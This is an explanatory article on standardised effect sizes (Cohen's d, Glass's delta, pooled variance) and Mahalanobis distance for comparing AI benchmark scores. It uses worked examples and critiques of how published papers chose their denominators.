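# Standardised effect size and Mahalanobis distance for comparing two AI systems' scores

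## Why a gap between two scores needs a measure of spread

The standardised mean difference measures how far apart two averages are by dividing the difference between them by a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the individual values are. Psychologists call it Cohen's d. Mahalanobis distance, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed in the 1920s, extends this to several measurements at once. With only one measurement, it equals d without the plus or minus sign. Both measures are useful for comparing AI systems. The usual evidence that one system is better than another is a higher average on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, but the averages alone don't show whether the difference is large or small.

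### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark score is the mean of the marks for all the questions. A "question" can be a quiz item or a programming task that takes hours, as long as it receives its own mark. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), the mark is typically 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, but it can also be a number in between.

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, answer the same 400 questions, and each answer gets a mark from 0 to 1. A half-working program, for example, might earn 0.5. A's marks add up to 280 and B's to 248, so their means are 0.70 and 0.62. The raw gap is 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

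Very different sets of marks can have a mean of 0.70. A could have earned exactly 0.70 on every question, or full marks on 280 of them and nothing on the other 120. The variance measures this difference by averaging the squared distance between each mark and the mean over all 400 questions. If A earns 1.0 on one question, the mark is 0.30 above A's mean, and the squared distance is 0.09. If A earns only 0.10 on another, the mark is 0.60 below the mean, and the squared distance is 0.36. The variance over all the questions is 0.09 for A and 0.1156 for B.

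The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the marks. It is 0.30 for A and 0.34 for B. To compute the variance, Wang divides the sum of squares by the number of questions, while Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides by one less than that number. With 400 questions, the choice changes the SD by about an eighth of one percent.

If every mark is either 0 or 1, the SD is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the mean mark, which equals the share of right answers. A system that gets 70% of such questions right therefore has an SD of 0.46. A's SD is smaller because many of its marks fall between 0 and 1.

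The correlation between the two systems' marks measures how far they do well and badly on the same questions. It is calculated from the covariance, which is the average over all questions of A's distance from its own mean multiplied by B's distance from its own mean, keeping the signs. Here the covariance is 0.0612. Dividing it by the product of the two SDs, 0.30 × 0.34, gives a correlation of 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. Miller describes a positive correlation as some agreement between two models about which questions are easy and which are hard, and he expects it even between unrelated models. Wang's data fit this, since models with similar overall accuracy also tended to do similarly on individual questions.

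### Chance, size and importance

A reader might ask whether luck could have produced the 8-point gap, whether the gap is large compared with the ordinary variation in marks, or whether it should change anything they do. These are separate questions, and much confusion about benchmark results comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

Luck comes in because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. Another draw of 400 would have given A a slightly different mean, and the standard error (SE) estimates how different. The formula is

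SE of a mean = SD / √(number of questions).

The square root of 400 is 20, so A's standard error is 0.30/20 = 0.015, or 1.5 points, and B's is 0.34/20 = 0.017, or 1.7 points. If we repeated the draw many times, about two thirds of A's means would be within 1.5 points of its mean on the whole pool.

The gap has an SE of its own. If A and B had answered two separate sets of 400 questions, it would be √(0.015² + 0.017²), or about 0.023. But they answered the same questions, and an easy draw helps both of them, so some of the luck cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. Miller's formula takes this into account through the correlation:

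SE of the gap = √(0.015² + 0.017² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.015 × 0.017) ≈ 0.0144.

The 8-point gap is therefore about 5.5 times its SE. Researchers conventionally treat a gap of more than 1.96 SEs as distinguishable from chance, or "statistically significant", so this one easily qualifies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.2 to 10.8 points.

The calculation is only as reliable as its SE. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that the SEs in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the SE here were 60% too small, the true SE would be 0.036 and the gap would be 2.2 times the true SE, which would still pass, but not by much.

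Many published gaps have a smaller margin than that. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is frequently within the noise. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming questions, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to reach significance, or by about 8 if the analysis takes into account that both models answered the same questions. Leaderboards that print means without SEs hide this uncertainty, and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) objects that they treat every difference in score as meaningful.

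Size is a different matter, and here the SD takes the place of the SE:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / SD.

A and B have different SDs, so we need a single SD to calculate d. The default is the square root of the pooled variance, an average of the two variances, which gives an SD of 0.32 here. Then d = 0.08/0.32 = 0.25, so A's mean is a quarter of a standard deviation above B's. Marks typically differ from their system's mean by about four times the gap between the two means. If each system's SD had been 0.08, the same 8-point gap would have given a d of 1.

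The SE and the SD are easy to mix up, partly because one comes from the other. The quickest way to tell them apart is to change the number of questions and leave everything else alone:

| Questions | SD (pooled) | SE of the gap | Gap divided by its SE | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.32 | 0.058 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.029 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.32 | 0.014 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.32 | 0.007 | 11.1 | 0.25 |
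| 6,400 | 0.32 | 0.004 | 22.2 | 0.25 |

With 25 questions the 8-point gap could easily be luck. With 6,400 there is no reasonable doubt about it. Yet the systems are exactly as far apart in the last row as in the first. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the SE, because the formula divides by a square root. It does nothing systematic to the SD, since adding questions of the same kind does not make the marks any more or less varied. (In real data both the means and the SDs would wobble a little from row to row, more so in the small samples, and the estimate of d would settle down as questions accumulated.)

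A large enough benchmark will therefore make any nonzero gap detectable. If A led B by half a point instead of 8, with the same SDs and correlation, the lead would become statistically significant at around 12,800 questions, even though d would be less than 0.02. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, makes the same point about repeated computer experiments and advises researchers to report the size of an effect first and use the significance test only to support it.

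In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and then counted the positive words in what those users wrote. The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* reports that, with more than 300,000 people in the comparison, the drop in positive words was far beyond what chance would explain, but it was only a tenth of a percentage point, with a d of 0.02.

A smaller gap can be significant when a larger one is not, if there is more evidence for it. Miller invents two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", and gives Galleon a lead of 2.5 points on MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 mathematics problems, and a deficit of 3.1 points on HumanEval. The lead on MATH is significant. The deficit on HumanEval is larger but not significant, because the benchmark has only 164 questions, which leaves an SE of 2.1 points. The HumanEval gap is still the larger one after standardising.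 With answers marked right or wrong, d is about 0.05 in Galleon's favour on MATH and about 0.09 in Dreadnought's favour on HumanEval. The HumanEval result does not show that the two models are equally good at programming. Its confidence interval runs from a 7.2-point deficit for Galleon to a 1-point lead, so a sizeable difference remains quite possible.

Neither calculation shows whether a gap matters in practice. Kirk's *Practical Significance* distinguishes whether a result is due to chance from whether it is useful in the real world. *Effect Sizes* gives the example of 19-year-olds, who might grow by an average of one centimetre over the following year. A big enough study would reliably detect that growth, but it would be too small for anyone to need larger clothes.

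Whether an eight-point gap between A and B matters depends on facts outside the scores. It may settle the choice for a company that must correct every faulty answer by hand, but not matter to one that would have to pay ten times as much to run A. It is sensible to set a margin, the smallest raw gap that would change the decision, before seeing the results.

### Where the two measures came from

Cohen's d grew out of work on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a review of one year of a psychology journal and found that the average study had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. To plan a better study, researchers need some idea of how large the effect is likely to be, in terms that work for any test or questionnaire. Cohen supplied such measures in a handbook on power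 analysis, first published in 1969, and d is the one for comparing two means. In his short 1992 summary, *A Power Primer*, he defines d as the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation within the populations.

Mahalanobis had met a related problem decades earlier, when he wanted to compare body measurements of Anglo-Indian men in Calcutta with those of Indian castes and tribes. The available tool was the British statistician Karl Pearson's "coefficient of racial likeness". In *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta*, Mahalanobis (1931) accepted the coefficient as an adequate test of whether groups diverged, but not as a measure of how much they diverged, because it depended too strongly on the number of people sampled. He therefore dropped the sample-size factor, which gave an early form of the squared distance now named after him. His objection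 applies equally to the fourth column of the table above, which grows with sample size even though the two systems do not change.

The data in Mahalanobis's account came from living people, though short histories often say he devised the measure to compare skulls. McLachlan's *Mahalanobis Distance* lists skull measurement among the measure's first applications.

### A number without units

Neither measure has units. The gap divided by the SD gives a d of 0.25 whether the marks are fractions (0.08 / 0.32), percentages (8 / 32) or points on a scale from 0 to 500 (40 / 160). Cohen calls such measures "scale free". In his example, IQ scores have an SD of 15, so a d of 0.5 corresponds to 7.5 IQ points.

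Standardising is most useful when the original scale means little to the reader. A psychologist who knows a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 20 may have no feel for a 3-point change on one that runs from 0 to 50, and *Effect Sizes* gives this as a main reason to standardise. The drawback is that d depends on both the gap and the spread. A half-point difference on a seven-point scale gives a d of 0.5 if the SD is 1 and 0.25 if the SD is 2, and a reader who sees only the two values of d cannot tell whether the gaps or the spreads differed.

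For that reason, *Effect Sizes* says there are good arguments for preferring the original units wherever possible, and Krishnamachari puts the raw difference first in any report of a result, with standardised figures as a supplement. Benchmark scores are often easy enough to understand in their original units. Most people can use the statement "A scored 8 points higher than B on 400 questions", and adding a d of 0.25 shows how those 8 points compare with the variation from one question to the next.

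## Which observations to compare and which spread to divide by

The d of 0.25 for systems A and B depends on which observations are compared. It divides the 8-point gap by 0.32, the SD of marks across questions. If each system answered the same 400 questions ten times, and its average typically moved by about one point between runs, the SD of those averages would be 0.01 and d would be 0.08/0.01 = 8.

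Both calculations are correct. A d of 0.25 means the gap is a quarter of the usual variation in marks between questions. A d of 8 means the two averages would almost never change order if both systems repeated this set of questions. The gap is the same in both, but a reader who sees "d = 8" with no explanation could easily think A is 32 times further ahead than with a d of 0.25.

### What counts as one observation

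An observation is whatever contributes one number to the SD. In AI evaluation it can be a question, a run, a whole benchmark or a model. The table shows an 8-point gap divided by the SD for each choice. The SDs in the last two rows are invented but realistic in size.

| One observation | SD | d | What the 8-point gap is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark on one question | 0.32 | 0.25 | Variation in marks from question to question |
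| The average of one run | 0.01 | 8 | Changes in a system's score when it repeats the same questions |
| The average on one benchmark | 0.16 | 0.5 | Variation in a system's scores from benchmark to benchmark |
| The average of one model | 0.10 | 0.8 | Differences among models |

In the benchmark row, the 8 points are the average gap between two systems over several benchmarks. The model row applies when researchers compare two methods, such as two ways of writing the prompt, on several models.

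The run-to-run SD is so small because each run's score is an average of 400 marks, and most of the luck in individual answers cancels out. If the mark on each question has a variance of 0.04 between attempts, the average of 400 marks has an SD of √(0.04/400), or 0.01. With 1,600 questions, the SD would be 0.005 and d would be 16. So the run-to-run SD shrinks as the benchmark grows, just as an SE does.

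Wang gives an example with no run-to-run variation. One model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. The run-to-run SD is zero, so dividing by it would make d infinite. Dividing by the question-level SD of 0.5 gives a d of 0.04. The second model is not reliably better, because its two-question lead could easily reverse on another 100 questions.

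Run-to-run variation is still the right measure of spread for some purposes. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where only a candidate's score on that list matters. Most benchmarks stand in for a wider ability, and Wang considers it a mistake to measure their noise only by repeating the same questions. He cites the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as an example of this mistake.

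Krishnamachari recommends choosing as the unit the level at which the experiment's conditions are independently drawn afresh. Counting anything below that level as a separate observation is "pseudoreplication". A laboratory might train one model with a new recipe and one with the old, then test both on 10,000 questions. It has 10,000 observations of how those two models differ, but only one observation of each recipe. To learn how the recipes differ, it would have to train several models with each.

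Related questions raise a similar problem. MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. When Miller treated the 2,500 questions as independent, he got an SE of 0.86 points for one real model. Grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage tripled the SE. Grouping doesn't change the question-level SD, and so doesn't change d, but it shows that we know d less precisely than the number of questions would suggest.

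### How repeated runs change d

Language models usually include some randomness in their answers, so a system can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Many evaluators run each question several times and use its average mark. This steadies the score, but it also shrinks the SD, which adding more questions does not do. For K runs,

variance of the question averages = between-question variance + within-question variance / K.

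The between-question variance is the variance, across questions, of the system's long-run average mark on each question. It arises because some questions are harder for the system than others. The within-question variance is the variance of the system's marks across repeated attempts at a single question, averaged over all the questions.

Take two new systems, C and D, which get 74% and 66% of their answers right. Each answer is marked 0 or 1, so the variance of a single mark, averaged over the two systems, is about 0.21. Suppose 0.10 of this variance is between questions and 0.11 is within them, for both systems.

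| Runs per question | Variance of question averages | SD | d for the 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| No limit | 0.100 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Two papers could compare C with D on the same benchmark, find the same 8-point gap, and report d as 0.17 and 0.24 only because one used a single run and the other used ten. A paper that reports d from repeated runs should also state the number of runs.

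The single-run figure suits a reader who will ask the system each question once and use the answer. The figure for unlimited runs averages out random variation between attempts, so it suits a reader comparing the gap between the systems with differences in question difficulty.

Going from one run to an unlimited number multiplies d by √(1 + within-question variance / between-question variance), which is 1.45 for C and D. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the quantity under the square root. They had 16 models write programs for 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, with five attempts per problem under each of two prompts. LeetCode's own judge graded each program as pass or fail. Excluding two models whose settings differed, the quantity ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited repetition would therefore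 raise d by only 2 to 31%, and by 16% for the median model. The gain is small because a model typically passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

These results come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions at a temperature of 1, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Its between-question variance is 1/12 and its within-question variance is 1/6. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the answer it previously favoured, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-question variance falls to zero and the between-question variance rises to 1/4, while the average score stays at 50%.

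If two systems 8 points apart both had roughly these variances, a single run would give a d of 0.16 at either temperature. With unlimited runs, d would rise to 0.28 at the higher temperature and stay at 0.16 at the lower one. Wang found a similar trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Total noise in the gaps between models was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from the randomness of the answers at 0.8.

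Some analysts pool the marks from all runs and treat each mark as a separate observation. This leaves d close to its single-run value but makes the confidence interval too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios, each run 30 times at a temperature of 0, where the answers hardly vary. Counting these 6,750 answers as independent observations would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

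Zhou and colleagues found that pooling can also err in the other direction. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new programming problems. It was about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone, because lasting differences in difficulty were counted as random variation. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

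### Estimating the two components

Estimating the components takes at least two runs and a table of marks with one row per question and one column per run. Wang calls the between-question part "data variance" and the within-question part "prediction variance". His method has these steps, with numbers that match system C after five runs:

1. Calculate the variance of the five marks in each row, dividing by five, and average the results over all the questions. Suppose this gives 0.088.
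2. Multiply by 5/4, or K/(K − 1) in general, because marks lie closer to their own average than to the true one. The within-question variance is 0.110.
3. Calculate the variance of the row averages. Suppose this is 0.122.
4. Subtract a fifth of the within-question variance, 0.022, which is the luck that five runs have not averaged away. The between-question variance is 0.100.

The correction for a small number of runs can matter a lot. Wang tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using about 1,000 answers per problem from each model as the truth. He drew only five answers per problem and estimated the between-question variance of the difference between two models. Without the correction, the estimates were typically off by about 70%, even in simulations with 2,000 problems. Adding problems doesn't reduce this error because the bias is the same on every problem.

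The SD of the run averages is a poor choice of spread to divide by. It omits the between-question variance and measures run-to-run noise imprecisely, since five runs give only five averages. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, estimates from the run averages had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual marks.

In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran nine models three times on each of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language. Another language model marked the responses against a list of criteria. Differences between tasks accounted for 85 to 92% of the total variance, so the researchers concluded that three runs were enough to keep the remaining noise low.

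That percentage describes three-run averages and would be lower for a single run. Their formula divides the within-task variance by three before adding it to the total. It also uses the variance of the three-run averages as the between-task part, although those averages still include some chance variation. Undoing both steps gives a between-task share of roughly 61 to 78% for a single run. Zhou and colleagues' single-run shares for programming problems ranged from 59 to 95%. On L2-Bench, going from three runs to an unlimited number would raise d by only 5 to 10%.

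Within-question variance can come from the judge scoring the answers as well as from the system under test. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored answers to 29 questions over 50 trials. Differences between questions produced 55.3% of the variance in scores, and the judges' inconsistency produced the other 44.7%. Edgell and colleagues checked their judge for this problem on a small sample, and it gave the same pass or fail verdict all three times on each of the 76 criteria.

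Their results are also enough to compute a question-level d. The top two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, scored 85.5% and 84.1%, with SEs of 0.34 and 0.35 points. Multiplying either SE by the square root of the number of questions, 1,000, gives an SD of about 11 points, so d for the 1.4-point gap is about 0.13. Dividing the gap by the SE instead of the SD would wrongly give a d of about 4.

### A d of 10.98 from adding two examples to a prompt

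Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. They scored the models by F1, which rises when a model finds more of the articles on a topic and falls when it includes articles that don't belong there, and averaged it over the four topics. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.525 with no examples and 0.866 with two. Dwivedi and Soni report a d of 10.98 for this improvement.

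Their formula treats each article as one observation and divides by the pooled SD. But a gap of 0.341 and a d of 10.98 imply a denominator of 0.031, which is far too small for the spread of marks on individual articles. The topics are similar in size, so F1 should be close to the share of articles the model sorted correctly. Right-or-wrong marks with averages of 0.525 and 0.866 have SDs of 0.50 and 0.34, which pool to 0.43. Dividing the gap by 0.43 gives a d of about 0.8.

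Dwivedi and Soni caution against reading 10.98 as a precise quantity. They attribute its size partly to near-zero variance in the condition without examples, where they say the model fails in a highly consistent way. This can't be the full explanation, because the model is right about half the time in that condition, which gives nearly the largest variance that right-or-wrong marks allow. Even if the variance without examples were zero, the spread in the two-example condition would keep the pooled SD at 0.24 and d at about 1.4.

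The paper more likely divided by an SE. With 200 articles, an SD of 0.43 corresponds to an SE of 0.030, almost exactly the implied figure. The paper's other results fit this too. It reports a d of 1.70 for Gemini Flash Lite, a Google model, with a p-value of 0.23, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large 23% of the time. A true d of 1.70 with 200 articles in each condition would put the gap about 17 SEs from zero, and the p-value would be tiny. If 1.70 is instead the gap divided by the SE of one score, the gap is 1.2 times its own SE, which gives a p-value of 0.23.

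The two examples helped Llama a lot, improving its score by 34 points. The figure of 10.98 is good evidence that the improvement was not luck, but 0.8 is a much better measure of its size.

### A d of 2.85 between two ways of marking

*EQUATOR* (Bernard, Das and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of marking rather than two systems. Human markers had scored nine models' answers to a set of open-ended reasoning questions. The paper's automatic method gives an answer 100 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. All nine models scored lower under the automatic method. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 57.5 to 41.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 53.9 to 19.9.

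Each observation is one model's fall in score. The nine falls had a mean of 20.38 points and an SD of 7.16, so d = 20.38 / 7.16 = 2.85. This version of d is called d_z because it divides by the SD of the paired differences. It is high here because the models' scores fell by fairly similar amounts, between 12 and 34 points.

The same 20-point fall is much smaller relative to the variation in individual answers. Bernard and colleagues give SDs of 32 to 36 points for answers under human marking and 34 to 49 under their own method. Pooling these gives an SD of about 39 points, so d is about 0.5.

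They take 2.85 as support for the view that traditional marking overestimates what language models can do. The figure can't establish this, because any stricter marker would lower every model's score, whether or not its marks were more accurate. It also doesn't measure how far apart two of the models are. To compare GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a reader would need the marks on individual questions.

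### An "effect size" of 41.70 across languages

Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, studied systems that pick out names in text, using 61 datasets in 51 languages. A system based on the language model Glot500 beat one based on mBERT, an older model, by an average of 12.24 F1 points, with an SE of about 0.29 points. Their table lists the gap divided by its SE, 41.70, under the heading "effect size".

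They define the term explicitly and treat values beyond about 2 as statistically significant, but a reader who skips the definition might mistake 41.70 for a Cohen's d. The figure measures how easily chance could explain the gap, and it depends heavily on the amount of data. When they repeatedly drew ten of the 61 datasets at random in a simulation, it fell to 3.61. The average gap should be the same in such draws, but its SE is more than ten times larger because the choice of languages can change the result considerably.

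The same data give a d if each dataset counts as one observation. The SD of scores across datasets was 6.30 points for the Glot500 system and 14.38 for the mBERT system. The pooled SD is about 11 points, and d is about 1.1.

The possible denominators differed widely in the team's question-answering experiment. Four models' scores had SDs of 5 to 12 points between languages. Within a single language, repeating the answers and resampling the questions moved a score by only 0.7 to 1.5 points on average. An 8-point gap would give a d of 0.7 to 1.6 with the between-language SDs and 5 to 11 with the within-language ones.

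### How to recognise the denominator

Dividing the raw gap by the reported d gives the denominator, and its size is often enough to identify which spread was used. Right-or-wrong marks from a single run have an SD between 0.30 and 0.50 whenever the score is between 10% and 90%, so a denominator of 0.02 is probably an SE or a run-to-run SD. With such marks, a d of 1 requires a gap of at least 33 points. If a paper reports a 5-point gap and a d of 2, the denominator must be something other than the SD of the marks.

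| Denominator | Signs in the write-up | If the benchmark had more questions |
|---|---|---|
| SD across questions, one run | Sample size equals the number of questions | No systematic change |
| SD of question averages | "Mean of K samples per question" | No systematic change, but it shrinks with more runs |
| SD across runs | "± SD over five seeds", or a sample size of 3 to 10 | Shrinks |
| SE | Confidence intervals, z-scores, or a threshold of about 2 | Shrinks |
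| SD across models or benchmarks | Sample size equals the number of models or datasets | Changes little |

An SE and a run-to-run SD can be nearly the same size, so readers can tell them apart only from the description of the method. The ± sign alone doesn't show which one is reported, because authors use it for SDs, SEs and the half-width of a confidence interval.

The reader can also check d against the p-value. When each system has n independent marks, the gap divided by its SE should be about d × √(n/2), or more if the two systems' marks are positively correlated. With 400 questions, a d of 0.25 should mean a gap of at least 3.5 SEs and a p-value below 0.001. If the paper reports such a gap as insignificant, either its d or its test used a unit of observation other than the single question. If the questions are marked right or wrong, the reader can then ignore the reported d and calculate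 one from the two percentages.

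## Unpaired results and the choice of pooled variance

Two systems' results are unpaired when we can't match their scores on the same question. Wang compares this to exams. If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, B may have done better only because last year's questions were easier. Cost is a common reason for unpaired results in AI evaluation. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* reports that volunteers who add benchmarks to inspect_evals, a public collection of evaluations, often test a model on a random 10 to 20% of the questions, or on as many as $100 will pay for. Unless two evaluators draw the same subset, their results are unpaired.

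Readers can still calculate d when both systems answered the same questions but the developers published only means and SDs, because the pooled SD doesn't depend on how the marks are paired. However, their estimate of the gap is less precise. For A and B, ignoring the pairing raises the SE of the 8-point gap from 1.4 to 2.3 points and widens the 95% confidence interval from 5.2–10.8 points to 3.6–12.4.

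Some developers publish SEs instead of SDs. Multiplying an SE by the square root of the number of questions gives the SD, if the developer calculated the SE correctly. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong marks even for scores that include partial credit, which tends to make the SE too large. If the developers of A and B had done the same, a reader would calculate SDs of 0.46 and 0.49 instead of 0.30 and 0.34, and a d of 0.17 instead of 0.25.

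### The pooled variance

The pooled variance, whose square root is the default denominator, gives more weight to the system with more questions:

pooled variance = [(n_A − 1) × variance of A + (n_B − 1) × variance of B] / (n_A + n_B − 2)

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of questions that A and B answered. The weights, n_A − 1 and n_B − 1, are the degrees of freedom of the two variances. With 400 questions each, the calculation is

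(399 × 0.0900 + 399 × 0.1156) / 798 = 0.1028.

The square root is 0.321, and d is 0.25 as before. (With several scores per question, the same weighting of variances and covariances gives the pooled covariance matrix used in Mahalanobis distance.)

Each variance measures spread around that system's own mean, as *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains. Taking the SD of all 800 marks as one list makes d too small, because the gap between the systems' means adds to the spread. For A and B the error is tiny (0.248 instead of 0.250), but it grows with the gap.

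Weighting by sample size makes sense if the two systems have the same true variance. Both samples then estimate the same number, and the larger sample estimates it better. If the variances differ, the weights pull the pool towards whichever system answered more questions. Suppose A answered 400 questions and B only 100, with the same means and SDs as before:

(399 × 0.0900 + 99 × 0.1156) / 498 = 0.0951.

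The pooled SD falls to 0.308, close to A's SD of 0.30, and d rises to 0.26. With 100 questions for A and 400 for B, the pooled SD is 0.332 and d is 0.24.

### What unequal variances do

These changes are small because A and B have similar SDs. SDs can differ much more on a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong, because the SD then depends on the score. For example, if two more hypothetical systems, E and F, get 95% and 60% of their answers right, their variances are 0.0475 and 0.24, a fivefold difference. The table shows d for both pairs of systems with four different denominators.

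| Denominator | A 400 questions, B 400 | A 400, B 100 | E 1,000, F 100 | E 100, F 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled SD, weighted | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.37 | 0.74 |
| Square root of the plain average of the variances | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Higher scorer's SD | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Lower scorer's SD | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

E leads F by 35 points in both of the last two columns, but the weighted d is nearly twice as large when E has more questions. Delacre, Lakens and colleagues describe the general pattern in *Why Hedges’ g∗s based on the non-pooled standard deviation should be reported*. The weighted d is too small if the larger sample has the larger variance, and too large if it has the smaller variance.

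Some researchers argue for abandoning the weighted pool because equal variances are rare in practice. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018), in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, call it "indisputably" the best choice for two independent groups. Their recommendation assumes equal variances, and they gave both groups an SD of 15 in their simulations, so the two positions disagree less than they appear to.

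Delacre and colleagues simulated unequal variances and found very little bias in the weighted d, but they explain that this result is misleading. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and the true value here was also calculated with a weighted pool, so it too depends on the sample sizes. The weighted d for E and F is therefore an accurate estimate of a quantity that changes whenever someone tests one system on more questions.

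### The plain average

Averaging the two variances without weights avoids this problem. The standard objection is that the result describes an artificial population. For example, the denominator for E and F is 0.38, which is neither system's SD. Delacre and colleagues accept that this makes the result harder to interpret, but still recommend the unweighted average after simulating 1,008 combinations of sample size, variance and distribution.

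For benchmarks, the plain average of the two variances is usually the better default. It equals the weighted pool when both systems have the same number of questions, which is the most common case, and it is more stable when the numbers differ.

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compares personality scores from 400 female and 400 male runs for each combination of model and language, and divides the mean difference by the average of the two SDs instead of the square root of the average variance. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis*, prefer a geometric average, which with equal weights is the square root of the product of the two SDs, mainly because it allows an exactly unbiased estimate of d when the variances differ. All these methods give 0.25 for A and B. For E and F, the average SD gives 0.99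 and the geometric average 1.07, compared with 0.92 for the plain average of the variances. When the variances are very different, Shi and colleagues advise researchers to use subject knowledge to choose between the arithmetic and geometric versions.

### The baseline system's SD

Glass's delta divides the gap by the SD of one group only, normally the control group in an experiment. This is because, as *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* explains, a treatment can change how much people vary as well as their average, and the change in variation shouldn't affect the estimated size of the treatment's effect. The closest equivalent in AI is a comparison between an existing system and a modified version of it. Delta is 0.08 / 0.34 = 0.24 if B is the existing system, and 0.27 if A is.

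The choice of SD can noticeably change the effect size. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) compares teams of AI agents with and without a prompt that changed their personality. It reports both d, which divides by the pooled SD, and delta, which divides by the SD without the prompt. On a measure of team communication, Claude Sonnet 4 had a d of −1.17 and a delta of −0.88. If the two groups were the same size, these figures imply that the SD without the prompt was nearly three times the SD with it. The choice made little difference for GPT-4o, whose d of −12.39 and delta of −11.58 were both extreme. Its SDs were both only about 0.04.

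Two rival products have no obvious control, so an analyst could choose whichever SD gives the larger effect. Delta also estimates its denominator from only one sample, which makes it less precise if the variances are equal. Delacre and colleagues advise against it in general, because its accuracy depends heavily on conditions that researchers can't control.

In the R package effectsize, the order of the samples affects the size of delta as well as its sign. The package's guide, *Standardized Differences*, explains that the function for delta uses the SD of the second sample. Entering A first gives 0.24, while entering B first gives −0.27.

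### A reference SD for many systems

Pooling the variance separately for each pair of systems can make one system look better than another with the same mean. Suppose a third system, G, also averages 0.70 on the 400 questions, but each of its answers is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so its SD is 0.46. A and G both lead B by 8 points, but d is 0.25 for A over B and 0.20 for G over B. A reader who saw only these two values of d would think A was ahead of G.

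Using a single denominator for every comparison solves this. One option is the SD of a shared baseline, which *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* suggests for medical trials where several treatments share a control group. With B's SD as the denominator, both leads are 0.24.

Another option is a fixed reference SD from a wider group, which *Synthesis of depression outcomes reported on different scales* considers for depression questionnaires. Ideally, each questionnaire would have one SD from a large, representative population. If no such study exists, researchers can pool the SDs of all the trials that used the questionnaire. An evaluator could similarly pool the question-level variances of twenty systems on the same benchmark. If that gave a reference SD of 0.36, both A and G would lead B by 0.22, and the standardised gaps among all the systems would add up correctly.

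Some AI rankings use the SD of the models' average scores instead. *ScoringBench* (2026), which tests models that make predictions from tables of data, divides scores on each dataset by the SD across models. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) rescales its ratings for each task so that the models have a mean of 50 and an SD of 10. It says that a 10-point gap therefore "always means the same thing", one SD of separation, but the size of that SD depends on which models are ranked. Adding twenty weak models would increase the SD and shrink the gaps between all the others, even if their answers stayed the same. Anyone who publishes a reference SD should therefore state its value, list the systems used to calculate it and keep it fixed.

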